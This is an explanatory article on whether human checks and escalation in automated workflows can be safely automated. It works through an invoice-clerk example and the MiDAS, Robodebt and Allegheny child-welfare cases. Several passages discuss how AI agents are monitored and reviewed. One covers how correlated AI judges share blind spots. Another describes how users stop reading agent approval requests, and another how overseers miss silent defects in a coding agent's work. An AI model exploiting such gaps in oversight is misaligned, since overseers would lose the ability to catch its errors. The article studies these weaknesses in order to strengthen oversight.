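# Human checks in automated workflows and whether the judgment before escalation can be safely automated

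## What a person adds as a check in an automated workflow

In an automated workflow, software takes a stream of cases, such as benefit claims, medical images, customer complaints or changes to a program, through a series of steps. Many of these workflows still involve a person. A human check is a point where a person can notice an error and stop, change or pass on the case. Escalation means passing the case to someone with more authority, information or time instead of acting on it.

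Organisations have always had reasons to cut these checks, since people are slow, cost money and let errors through. More recently, software has begun to decide which cases need a person's attention. Whether that is safe depends on what the person was contributing, which is hard to establish.

### The clerk and the invoices

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month. Software compares each one with the purchase order and the delivery record, stops those that do not match and schedules the rest for payment. Before the payments go out, a clerk looks through them and can hold any of them.

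One morning the clerk sees a bill from a haulage firm that has invoiced on the 28th of every month for six years. This one is dated the 11th and names a new bank account. Every field the software compares is in order, and no rule covers what is odd about the bill. The clerk notices it anyway. She then judges whether it matters, because suppliers do change banks, and decides whether to settle it herself or take it to the finance manager.

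Noticing, judging and escalating can each fail separately. A clerk can spot the new account and wrongly think it harmless, or worry about it but keep quiet because the manager is busy. Software can also automate one step without the others. A rule that sends every invoice above $50,000 to the manager automates escalation but doesn't check for new accounts.

The usual argument for keeping a person in the workflow is that people notice problems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat the variability of human work as a liability to control, even though few of their safety measures would work without it. The paper doesn't measure this benefit, and human variability will also produce mistakes. Two rates describe how well any check performs, whether human or software: its miss rate, the share of real errors it lets through, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless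 cases it flags.

### How long an error stays catchable

The detection interval is the time someone has to catch an error after it arises and before its effect becomes hard to reverse. If the company pays an honest supplier twice, the interval is long, because the supplier can credit the money to the next bill. If the money goes to a fraudster, the interval may end within hours of the transfer. A clerk who reviews payments the morning after they go out is a decent check on double payments but not on fraud.

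*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much review work AI developers have turned over to AI agents, divides the delay into the time from an agent's action to a flag from the monitoring software, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. A surge of flags can lengthen the total even if the monitoring is accurate. In the invoice office, the software might flag a bill on Monday, the clerk might open it on Wednesday and the supplier might return her call on Friday. If payments go out on Thursday, the money is gone before the supplier calls, even though everyone did their job.

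Process-safety engineers, who design protection for refineries and chemical plants, have had to estimate how much a person in this position reduces risk. They use layer of protection analysis, which treats an accident as the failure of several barriers and assigns each barrier a factor by which it reduces the risk. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of the barriers. Engineers customarily assume that the operator reduces the risk by a factor of about ten at most, which means the response fails about one time in ten.

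*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for its inspectors, classes an alarm plus an operator's response as "low integrity" if it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. A site can claim more only if it treats the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system and meets a stricter standard. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes wider variation in practice, with some companies giving alarms no credit and others allowing a hundredfold risk reduction.

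To receive this credit, according to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a barrier must be independent of the other barriers and of whatever started the accident. It must also be fast enough, people must keep it in practice, and someone must have validated its assumed failure rate. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for alarm levels that leave operators time to finish their response before the plant's condition worsens. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* estimates the time to decide separately from the time to act.

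The tenfold figure does not apply directly to the clerk. An alarm alerts the plant operator to the problem, so the operator's credit is for judging and acting. The clerk has to find any errors in payments that the software has already passed.

### Two clerks who each catch half

Of the 10,000 invoices, suppose 100 are wrong. The software stops 90 and misses 10, a miss rate of 10%.

The company now tests two clerks, Anna and Ben, on all 100 wrong invoices mixed in with good ones, and each finds 50. Anna's 50 are spread evenly over the errors, so she finds 5 of the 10 that the software missed. Ben looks for the same things as the software, such as totals that do not add up and missing order numbers. So 49 of his 50 are among the 90 that the software stops anyway, and only 1 is an error that the software missed.

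Anna and Ben differ in their conditional catch rate, the share of errors missed by one check that the next check catches. Anna's is 50% and Ben's is 10%. In the plant engineer's terms, Anna halves the remaining risk and Ben divides it by 1.1. A clerk would have to catch 9 of the 10 missed errors to earn the customary tenfold credit. Multiplying the two miss rates (10% times 50%, so 5% of errors get through) gives the right answer for Anna but the wrong one for Ben, because it assumes that the two checks fail independently. A check's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its conditional catch rate, which determines how much the check adds.

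AI checkers often share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested a panel of nine leading language models from seven families and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. The task was judging how sentences relate logically, so the figure will not apply exactly to invoices. But a company that replaces its clerk with a second model should suspect that the second model will miss many of the same errors as the first.

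*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food-assistance programme, shows the same effect at scale. When reviewers looked only at cases the AI flagged, and the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When ordinary review ran alongside the AI, 25 reached it, even though the AI flagged only 60% of those errors. This advantage depends on the assumption that people can see some types of error that the AI cannot.

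Estimating what Anna adds requires two more adjustments. The first is for errors that would have been corrected without her. Perhaps 2 of her 5 catches are double payments that honest suppliers would have returned anyway. Her safety margin, the number of errors she catches that no other step would have caught in time, is then 3. The second adjustment is for her false alarm rate. If she wrongly holds 2% of the 9,900 sound invoices, she makes 198 needless holds and 5 correct ones.

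To find out which clerk it has, the company could slip known-bad invoices into the stream the clerk approves and count how many the clerk catches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of test for reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar one for AI developers, and reports that none had yet published one for the human reviewers behind their monitoring software. However, planted errors only test for mistakes that someone has thought of, and the invoices that slipped past the software may be wrong in ways nobody thought of. The company could instead re-examine a random sample of approved payments in depth, but with 10 errors in 9,910 payments, a sample of 500 would contain only about half an error on average.

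### When to ask

Back to the haulage bill. The clerk has noticed the new account and thinks the invoice is probably fine. Let p be the probability that paying it is right. If she pays, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If she asks the manager, she incurs the cost of asking, which is mostly the manager's time. She should therefore pass the case on when

(1 − p) × cost of error > cost of asking,

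which rearranges to

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of error).

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, the confidence level below which a case should be escalated. Suppose a wrong payment costs $400 to correct and the manager's attention costs $100. The ratio is 4, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At 70% confidence, paying has an expected cost of $120, so she asks the manager. At 80%, the expected cost is $80, so she pays. If the error would cost $5,000, she should ask unless she is at least 98% sure.

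In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this rule for language models that act on a person's behalf, whose thresholds vary widely in practice. They prove that the rule's threshold has a lower expected loss than any other if the confidence estimates are accurate, and that a constant bias in those estimates raises the expected loss. For example, a clerk who should act only when she is at least 75% likely to be right, but always overestimates that likelihood by 15 points, will act when it is as low as 60%.

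The rule also assumes that the manager is always right. If the manager is right only 90% of the time, asking can lead to an error too, and the threshold falls to 90% − 25% = 65%. A more serious gap is that the rule doesn't explain how the clerk arrives at p. A clerk who has noticed nothing wrong is close to certain about every invoice, so she won't ask, whatever the threshold. The formula covers the decision to escalate, which is probably the easiest part of her job to automate, but leaves out the noticing on which that decision depends.

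Even escalation depends on the system assigning low confidence to the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while the other needed 29.6%.

A related calculation can show whether the clerk should check payments at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed defect leads to 600 minutes of work later. Under these assumptions, checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of the items are defective. About 0.1% of the company's scheduled payments are wrong after the software has done its work. With the same five-minute search time, Lijo's formula implies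 that the clerk should check only if a bad payment takes more than about 83 hours of work to undo. This is a strong argument for dropping the check for routine errors, or for limiting it to the few payments where a mistake would be ruinous.

But this argument holds only if the error rate is no higher than 0.1%. Lijo estimates that showing this with 95% confidence takes an audit of about 3,000 invoices that finds no errors.

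### The case against relying on people

So far we have assumed that the clerk is attentive and has a fixed catch rate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic reasons to doubt that such a person exists. She was writing about process plants and flight decks, where automation had left operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurred.

Bainbridge's argument starts from vigilance experiments, which had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. At half a minute per invoice, the clerk sees a genuine error roughly once in eight hours of checking. Bainbridge reasoned that an automatic alarm should therefore watch for rare faults, but that somebody must then notice when the alarm is not working, and the operator will not do that well after a long stretch without trouble.

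Making the operator keep a log doesn't help either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." The same applies to modern governance tooling, the software that records, routes or restricts automated decisions. A log entry with the clerk's name on it is evidence that she clicked, but she may have done so without considering the decision.

The company installed the automation because it does the job better than a person. If designers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster and weighs more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge thought monitoring such a system was an impossible task for the operator, who can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough for the job, it is unclear on what grounds she should overrule the machine.

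Skill also decays. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later supervisors would lack their knowledge. A clerk who has never processed a haulier's bill doesn't know what a normal one looks like.

She still did not recommend removing the operator. She pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so designers still count on a person to fill the gaps. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for part of each shift or practice on simulators, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Her objection applies most strongly to a person who only watches, and less to a clerk who still handles some of the invoices herself.

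In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally stop for permission. They argue that users approve so many requests that they stop reading them and lose the skills they would need to spot a bad one. Their position paper relies on other people's evidence, some of it self-reports from programmers.

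Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without looking for contrary evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission). Complacency, a closely related problem, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they would for most clerks.

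*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes close to measuring a conditional catch rate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they missed more than half of the errors. These percentages are specific to the experiment, because the suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than the invoice software is.

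Other experiments found much smaller numbers, partly because they counted differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include all the assessments in which the advice was right. The experts had also made their own estimate first, and Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that people defer more when they see the machine's answer before forming their own. Time pressure did not change how often the experts dropped a correct judgment for wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

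*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment covered only errors of commission, whereas the clerk risks errors of omission because she sees only what the software let pass. The closest evidence is a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed a fault.

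The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting took extra work or when they thought well of AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduce the bias people pick up from an AI. This is compatible with the 2010 review, which held that instructions do not prevent automation bias but did not claim that they have no effect.

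### Whether a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. On the outcomes the experiments measured, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

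The average combines opposite results. When the human was better alone, the human and AI together beat either one (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, adding the human lowered performance (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns with the same design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. Tasks that involved choosing between options showed losses (g = −0.27), while those that involved creating something showed a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

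Payment approval is a choice between options, and for most invoices the software is surely more accurate than the clerk. The analysis is therefore evidence against using the clerk as a check, but weaker evidence than it seems. In nearly all the experiments, a person received the AI's answer and made the final decision on the same case, and the score was usually average performance over the whole set. A clerk who wrongly holds 198 sound invoices and stops 5 bad ones lowers average accuracy, but she may still be worth her salary if one of the 5 was a fraud. Only 3 of the experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the task. Their average effect was positive, though far from statistically significant.

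Later work has mostly confirmed the main finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which left open the possibility that newer systems would do better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 mostly newer papers. Human–AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better combined results. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the human audits covered only 30 papers per stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

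Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis found out if they had been right. Only 10 papers included any such feedback. Results leaned positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and negative without it (g = −0.17), though neither differed credibly from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also gave explanations (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). These are correlations across studies, and no experiment in the set varied the feedback itself.

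The clerk gets uneven feedback on her decisions. She soon learns from a phone call whether she was right to hold an invoice, but if she lets a bad one through, she may not find out until months later, if ever.

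## Benefit fraud and debt systems in Michigan and Australia that dropped the human check

In the 2010s, the governments of Michigan and Australia largely stopped having staff look into suspicious records before demanding money, and neither introduced an equivalent check. Michigan used software to determine whether people who had drawn unemployment benefit had committed fraud, and Australia used it to determine how much welfare recipients owed from past years.

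Both systems also relied on a bad rule about wages. A bad rule does damage with or without a human check, so it is harder to blame the harm on dropping the check.

### How a wage mismatch became fraud in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, its 2020 ruling on a lawsuit by five former claimants.

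Employers in Michigan reported wages every quarter, while claimants confirmed every two weeks that they were still eligible. The MiDAS software compared the two records and flagged a case as possible fraud if an employer had paid someone in the same quarter that the person drew benefits. Anyone who lost a job in the middle of a quarter could fit this pattern.

The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every week. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in 2014 and had been overpaid exactly $362 in each. The agency billed her for $4,706 plus a penalty of four times as much, $18,824. Cole cited the identical figures as evidence that the software had spread her wages.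 (She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case illustrates the calculation and not necessarily a false accusation.)

After flagging a claimant, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from for the second question. Claimants who had opted out of paper got an email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. The rest got a letter at their last known address. MiDAS searched six years back, so many of these people had stopped drawing benefits long before. When letters came back undeliverable, the agency kept writing to the same addresses.

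Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS's decision trees recorded that they had knowingly deceived the state. They did the same for anyone who ticked "I needed the money", or who answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, even if they had denied lying in their answer to the first question. Michigan law required a finding that the person had intended to mislead, which MiDAS had no way to establish.

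The software then sent two notices that had the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither notice referred to the other. One explained the overpayment, and the other accused the claimant of fraud without explaining why the agency thought the error was deliberate. Claimants had 30 days to protest, after which the state could intercept their tax refunds and garnish their wages.

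### What the staff did before and during MiDAS

Before MiDAS, the agency mailed questionnaires that people answered by hand, and staff decided whether a claimant had meant to deceive. They seem to have been slow to find fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a contractor on the project, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". This reluctance may well have let some real fraud through, but it was also the human check, since staff who hesitate to call someone a fraudster tend to look for another explanation first.

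Employees still worked on some cases. They could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, and the computer record shows either the employee's name or the word "batch" beside each stage. But they used the same decision trees as the software.

The case of Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, shows how little human involvement could add under those conditions. An employee opened the investigation in October 2014, and MiDAS mailed a questionnaire to an address where, by her account, she probably no longer lived. A notice sent to the same address came back in November. In December she phoned the agency and gave her new address, a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 a claims examiner found that she had committed fraud, and his manager approved the finding. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the entries in her file from that period.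 She won a late appeal in 2017.

An employee typed in the old handwritten answers of another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, and opened the cases. About four hours later, "batch" closed them. Another employee later swore that she had decided Pak's claims herself and that he had not responded. Pak had answered three questionnaires in 2012 and ignored two later ones because he thought they were duplicates.

### How many findings were wrong

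The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Since then, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information.

Staff also reviewed the old findings. The best-known figure, a 93% error rate reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an early batch. The final rate was lower and covered far more cases. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported on 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had decided, and 44% of the 22,589 where the computer had started the case and then referred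 it to an investigator. Altogether, it reversed 43,928 findings, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

There are three problems with treating the gap between 85% and 44% as a measure of the value of even a weak human check.

In most reversals, the agency concluded that the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversed finding doesn't mean that the claimant owed nothing. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply, so some reversals reflect a decision that failing to reply doesn't prove fraud, rather than new evidence about the person.

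Second, the line between the two groups is unclear. The agency had told the court that only about 14.8% of findings might count as "auto-adjudicated" as the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit used the term, but in its final review it put 64% in the computer-only group.

The third problem is the most serious. The review covered only findings of fraud, so if an investigator looked at a flag and dropped it, the case isn't in the data. The 44% is the share of investigators' accusations that were wrong, not the share of false flags they missed. Suppose investigators received 100 flags, of which 85 were false, the same mix as the computer's findings. For 44% of their accusations to be wrong, they must have accused the 15 real fraudsters and about 12 innocent people, and cleared the other 73. They would then have caught 86% of the false flags. But if investigators received stronger cases and cleared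 nobody, they caught none of the false flags, and the published figure would still be 44%. The court's description of staff following the software's own trees suggests that they caught few, but doesn't prove it.

The Michigan figures show that even when an investigator was involved, more than four in ten of the unappealed accusations were not upheld when reviewed, but they don't measure what the investigators prevented.

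### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's scheme began in July 2015 and went largely online the following year. It had several official names but is commonly known as Robodebt. The fullest account is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office held employers' reports of annual earnings. Robodebt divided those earnings by the number of fortnights in the period the employer had reported, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had declared to the benefits agency.

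Two hypothetical people, Mia and Tom, each earn $20,800 in a year from one employer. Both receive benefits for only the first 13 fortnights and declare no earnings in that time.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 | Year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's earnings | $0 | $1,600 each | $20,800 | $800 |
| Tom's earnings | $800 each | $800 each | $20,800 | $800 |

Mia had no shifts in the first half of the year, so her declarations were true and she owes nothing. Tom was earning $800 a fortnight and hid it. Under the rules of the time, a recipient could earn $104 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then lost 50 cents of benefit per dollar up to $254 and 60 cents per dollar above that. Tom should therefore have received $402.60 less each fortnight, and he owes $5,233.80.

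Averaging gives Mia the same debt because the annual figure is identical in both cases. However careful the arithmetic, telling the cases apart requires payslips.

Before 2015, compliance officers reviewed roughly 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, and much of their job was getting payslips. An officer would go through the person's file, contact them, and if necessary use legal powers to obtain pay records from the employer. Officers sometimes averaged income, but typically as a last resort. Robodebt instead sent recipients a letter asking them to confirm or correct the annual figure, and averaged it if they didn't supply fortnightly details. By late 2016 the department was sending as many as 20,000 letters a week.

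The person an error would hurt now had to catch it. This had an advantage, since Mia knew better than any officer when she had worked. But to correct an error, she had to receive the letter, understand that the annual figure would be split evenly, and find payslips that could be several years old from an employer that might have closed. She could not compel the employer to produce its records, as the officers had been able to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017, found that the first letters did not even give the number of the department's compliance helpline.

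### The rule or the missing person

Spreading wages evenly is a defensible way to choose records for review. The Michigan court saw nothing inherently wrong with using the method to investigate an overpayment, but thought it unfair to find fraud on that basis alone. If someone checks the flag, a false alarm leads only to a phone call, but without that check the recipient can lose thousands of dollars. Some of the harm usually blamed on the rule therefore came from removing the human check that had made it tolerable.

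Restoring the human check doesn't solve the problem if the person applies the same rule as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases in which staff had some involvement. Reviewers had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Averaging led to reversals in about 34 of every 100 cases reviewed, against 13 for all other reasons together. Like Ben, the clerk who checked for the same things as the software, the staff who handled the original cases were poorly placed to catch its errors. In Robodebt's first year, Australian officers likewise still handled the files but averaged the income of people who didn't send in details.

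In Australia, a better rule would probably have been enough for most cases, even without people checking them. Working out a benefit debt is arithmetic once the fortnightly earnings are known. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and a computer can use those figures to tell Mia from Tom. Some employers' records will be wrong, so people would still need a way to object, but the main source of false debts would be gone.

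Michigan is different because the state was accusing people of lying. Accurate weekly wages would have corrected many of the amounts, but they can't show whether someone who was overpaid had misread a form or set out to cheat. Most of the reversals depended on that question, as did the penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Someone had to hear the claimant's explanation and judge whether it was believable, but the state relied on a multiple-choice form with fraud as the default. The missing human check was therefore probably a larger cause of Michigan's false accusations than the faulty rule, while the faulty rule was probably the larger cause of Australia's false debts.

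Nobody ran the comparison that would confirm this, and Michigan had at least one other problem. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records pointing to a major fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. A better rule for dividing wages would not have fixed that fault, but an attentive investigator might have noticed that information was missing.

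### Why the systems ran for so long

MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for 22 months, and Robodebt ran for more than four years. People had the right to appeal under both systems, and months or years could pass before the state took any money, so in principle there was a long interval in which to detect errors.

Few people appealed. Michigan's review counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that had been resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed, so the appealed cases were about 7% of the total. Even if every one of those appeals corrected a wrong finding, appeals caught at most a tenth of the wrong findings. Many people couldn't appeal in time because they learned of the accusation only after the 30 days had passed.

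Appealing on time didn't necessarily help either. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He protested in time. The agency forwarded his protest to the hearings office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the state seized his tax refund. In September the agency finally read his submission, declared its findings void and returned the money.

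The appeals that did reach a judge should have alerted the agency to the problem. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the state's auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's findings that claimants had misled it. People who appeal have better cases than average, but 8% is still very low. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Each ruling corrected only one person's case, while the decision trees kept producing the same finding for everyone else.

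A second opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes the unit that collected the debts. When callers disputed a fraud finding, the unit's staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy forbade transferring calls between its toll-free numbers. The head of the unit had no power to stop a collection. When claimants went bankrupt, other staff assembled files for the state's lawyers, who could then oppose cancelling the debt, and no procedure required anyone to check whether the fraud finding was sound. Although all these people were part of the workflow, they did not provide a human check because they could not stop or change a case.

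Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Yet a month later she was still arguing with the US Department of Labor over whether federal rules forbade the practice. The agency also had a financial reason not to examine the system closely. MIRS News Service reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

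In Australia, the Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 nonetheless indicated that no change in the law was needed. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The department accepted his rulings for the individuals concerned and did not appeal. Decisions at Carney's level went unpublished, and an appeal might have produced a public ruling on the whole scheme. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed her reason to go to court. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, when a second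 lawsuit was close to a hearing and its own Solicitor-General had given an opinion that the debts had no legal basis.

A department that settles each case it is about to lose can keep its rule indefinitely. Appeals can check a system only if someone counts their outcomes and has the authority to stop the system when the outcomes look bad, and neither government had given anyone that job.

### Repayment and reform

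The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew.

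Michigan paid out smaller sums. The state began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and in January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the state had wrongly accused shared it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard. A separate $55 million fund was for people from whom the agency had collected before dealing with their protests or appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024). In 2023 the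 Sixth Circuit held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the officials Geskey and Moffet-Massey were immune from the remaining claims, partly because the four plaintiffs still in the case had received notices and a right to appeal before they lost any money.

Michigan's reforms restored the human check and fixed the rule. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes an agreement under which the agency obtains wage records that can be matched to a particular week, sends fraud findings by post as well as email, and does not collect while an appeal is pending. CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* reports that the agency has since replaced the online accounts in which MiDAS posted its notices.

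The Royal Commission recommended that Australia legislate for automated decisions, giving people a clear way to seek review and letting independent experts examine the business rules. The government accepted this in principle in 2023 and began consulting on a legal framework in 2024. It moved faster on appeals, opening a new Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. The tribunal has a panel that can take up cases raising systemic issues, so a ruling like Carney's could affect more than one person's debt.

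## Call screeners in Allegheny County who were shown wrong risk scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced risk-scoring software at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016 but left the decisions to its staff. For about 17 months, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores on many calls. Unlike Michigan's review, Allegheny's records include the cases that staff chose not to escalate, so researchers could compare what staff did when the score was right and when it was wrong.

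### The call and the score

Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours call the hotline. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. The other reports mostly concern neglect, such as poor hygiene, inadequate housing or a parent's drug use. A call screener recommends whether to investigate each of these reports ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out").

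*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes what happens when the county investigates a report. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. The agency may then open a case and offer or require services, and a court can order the child's removal. In about 9% of the discretionary reports that the county investigated between 2010 and 2019, a child was in foster care within three months.

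Screeners could already look families up in a county database with hundreds of items on earlier reports, arrests, jail and mental-health treatment. They had little guidance on how to weigh this information, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked at it. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* quotes Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, arguing that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information.

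The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns the database records into a number from 1 to 20. For each child, the first version predicted the chance of another report within two years if the county screened the call out, and the chance of foster care within two years if it investigated. It ranked each prediction in 20 bands, and the screener saw only the highest score across all the children. If one child scored 9 for another report and 12 for foster care, and a sibling scored 17 and 6, the screener saw 17.

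If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Staff could still screen the call out, but a supervisor had to approve the override and document the reasons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that screeners assessed the danger and made their recommendation before they ran the tool. A supervisor then saw the report and the score together and made the final decision.

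### What staff did with the wrong scores

The errors came from the database queries that supplied the tool with data. Some queries returned zero instead of a family's history, so the tool could score a parent with three earlier reports as if they had none.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment, an accident that creates a comparison researchers could not ethically set up on purpose. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and calls with no displayed score, which left 11,802 calls. For each call, they had the score on the screen and a corrected score from running the same model later on properly retrieved records. Some differences between the two scores arose because the records themselves had changed, for example when an investigation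 named a different perpetrator, but the researchers thought these mattered less than those caused by the fault.

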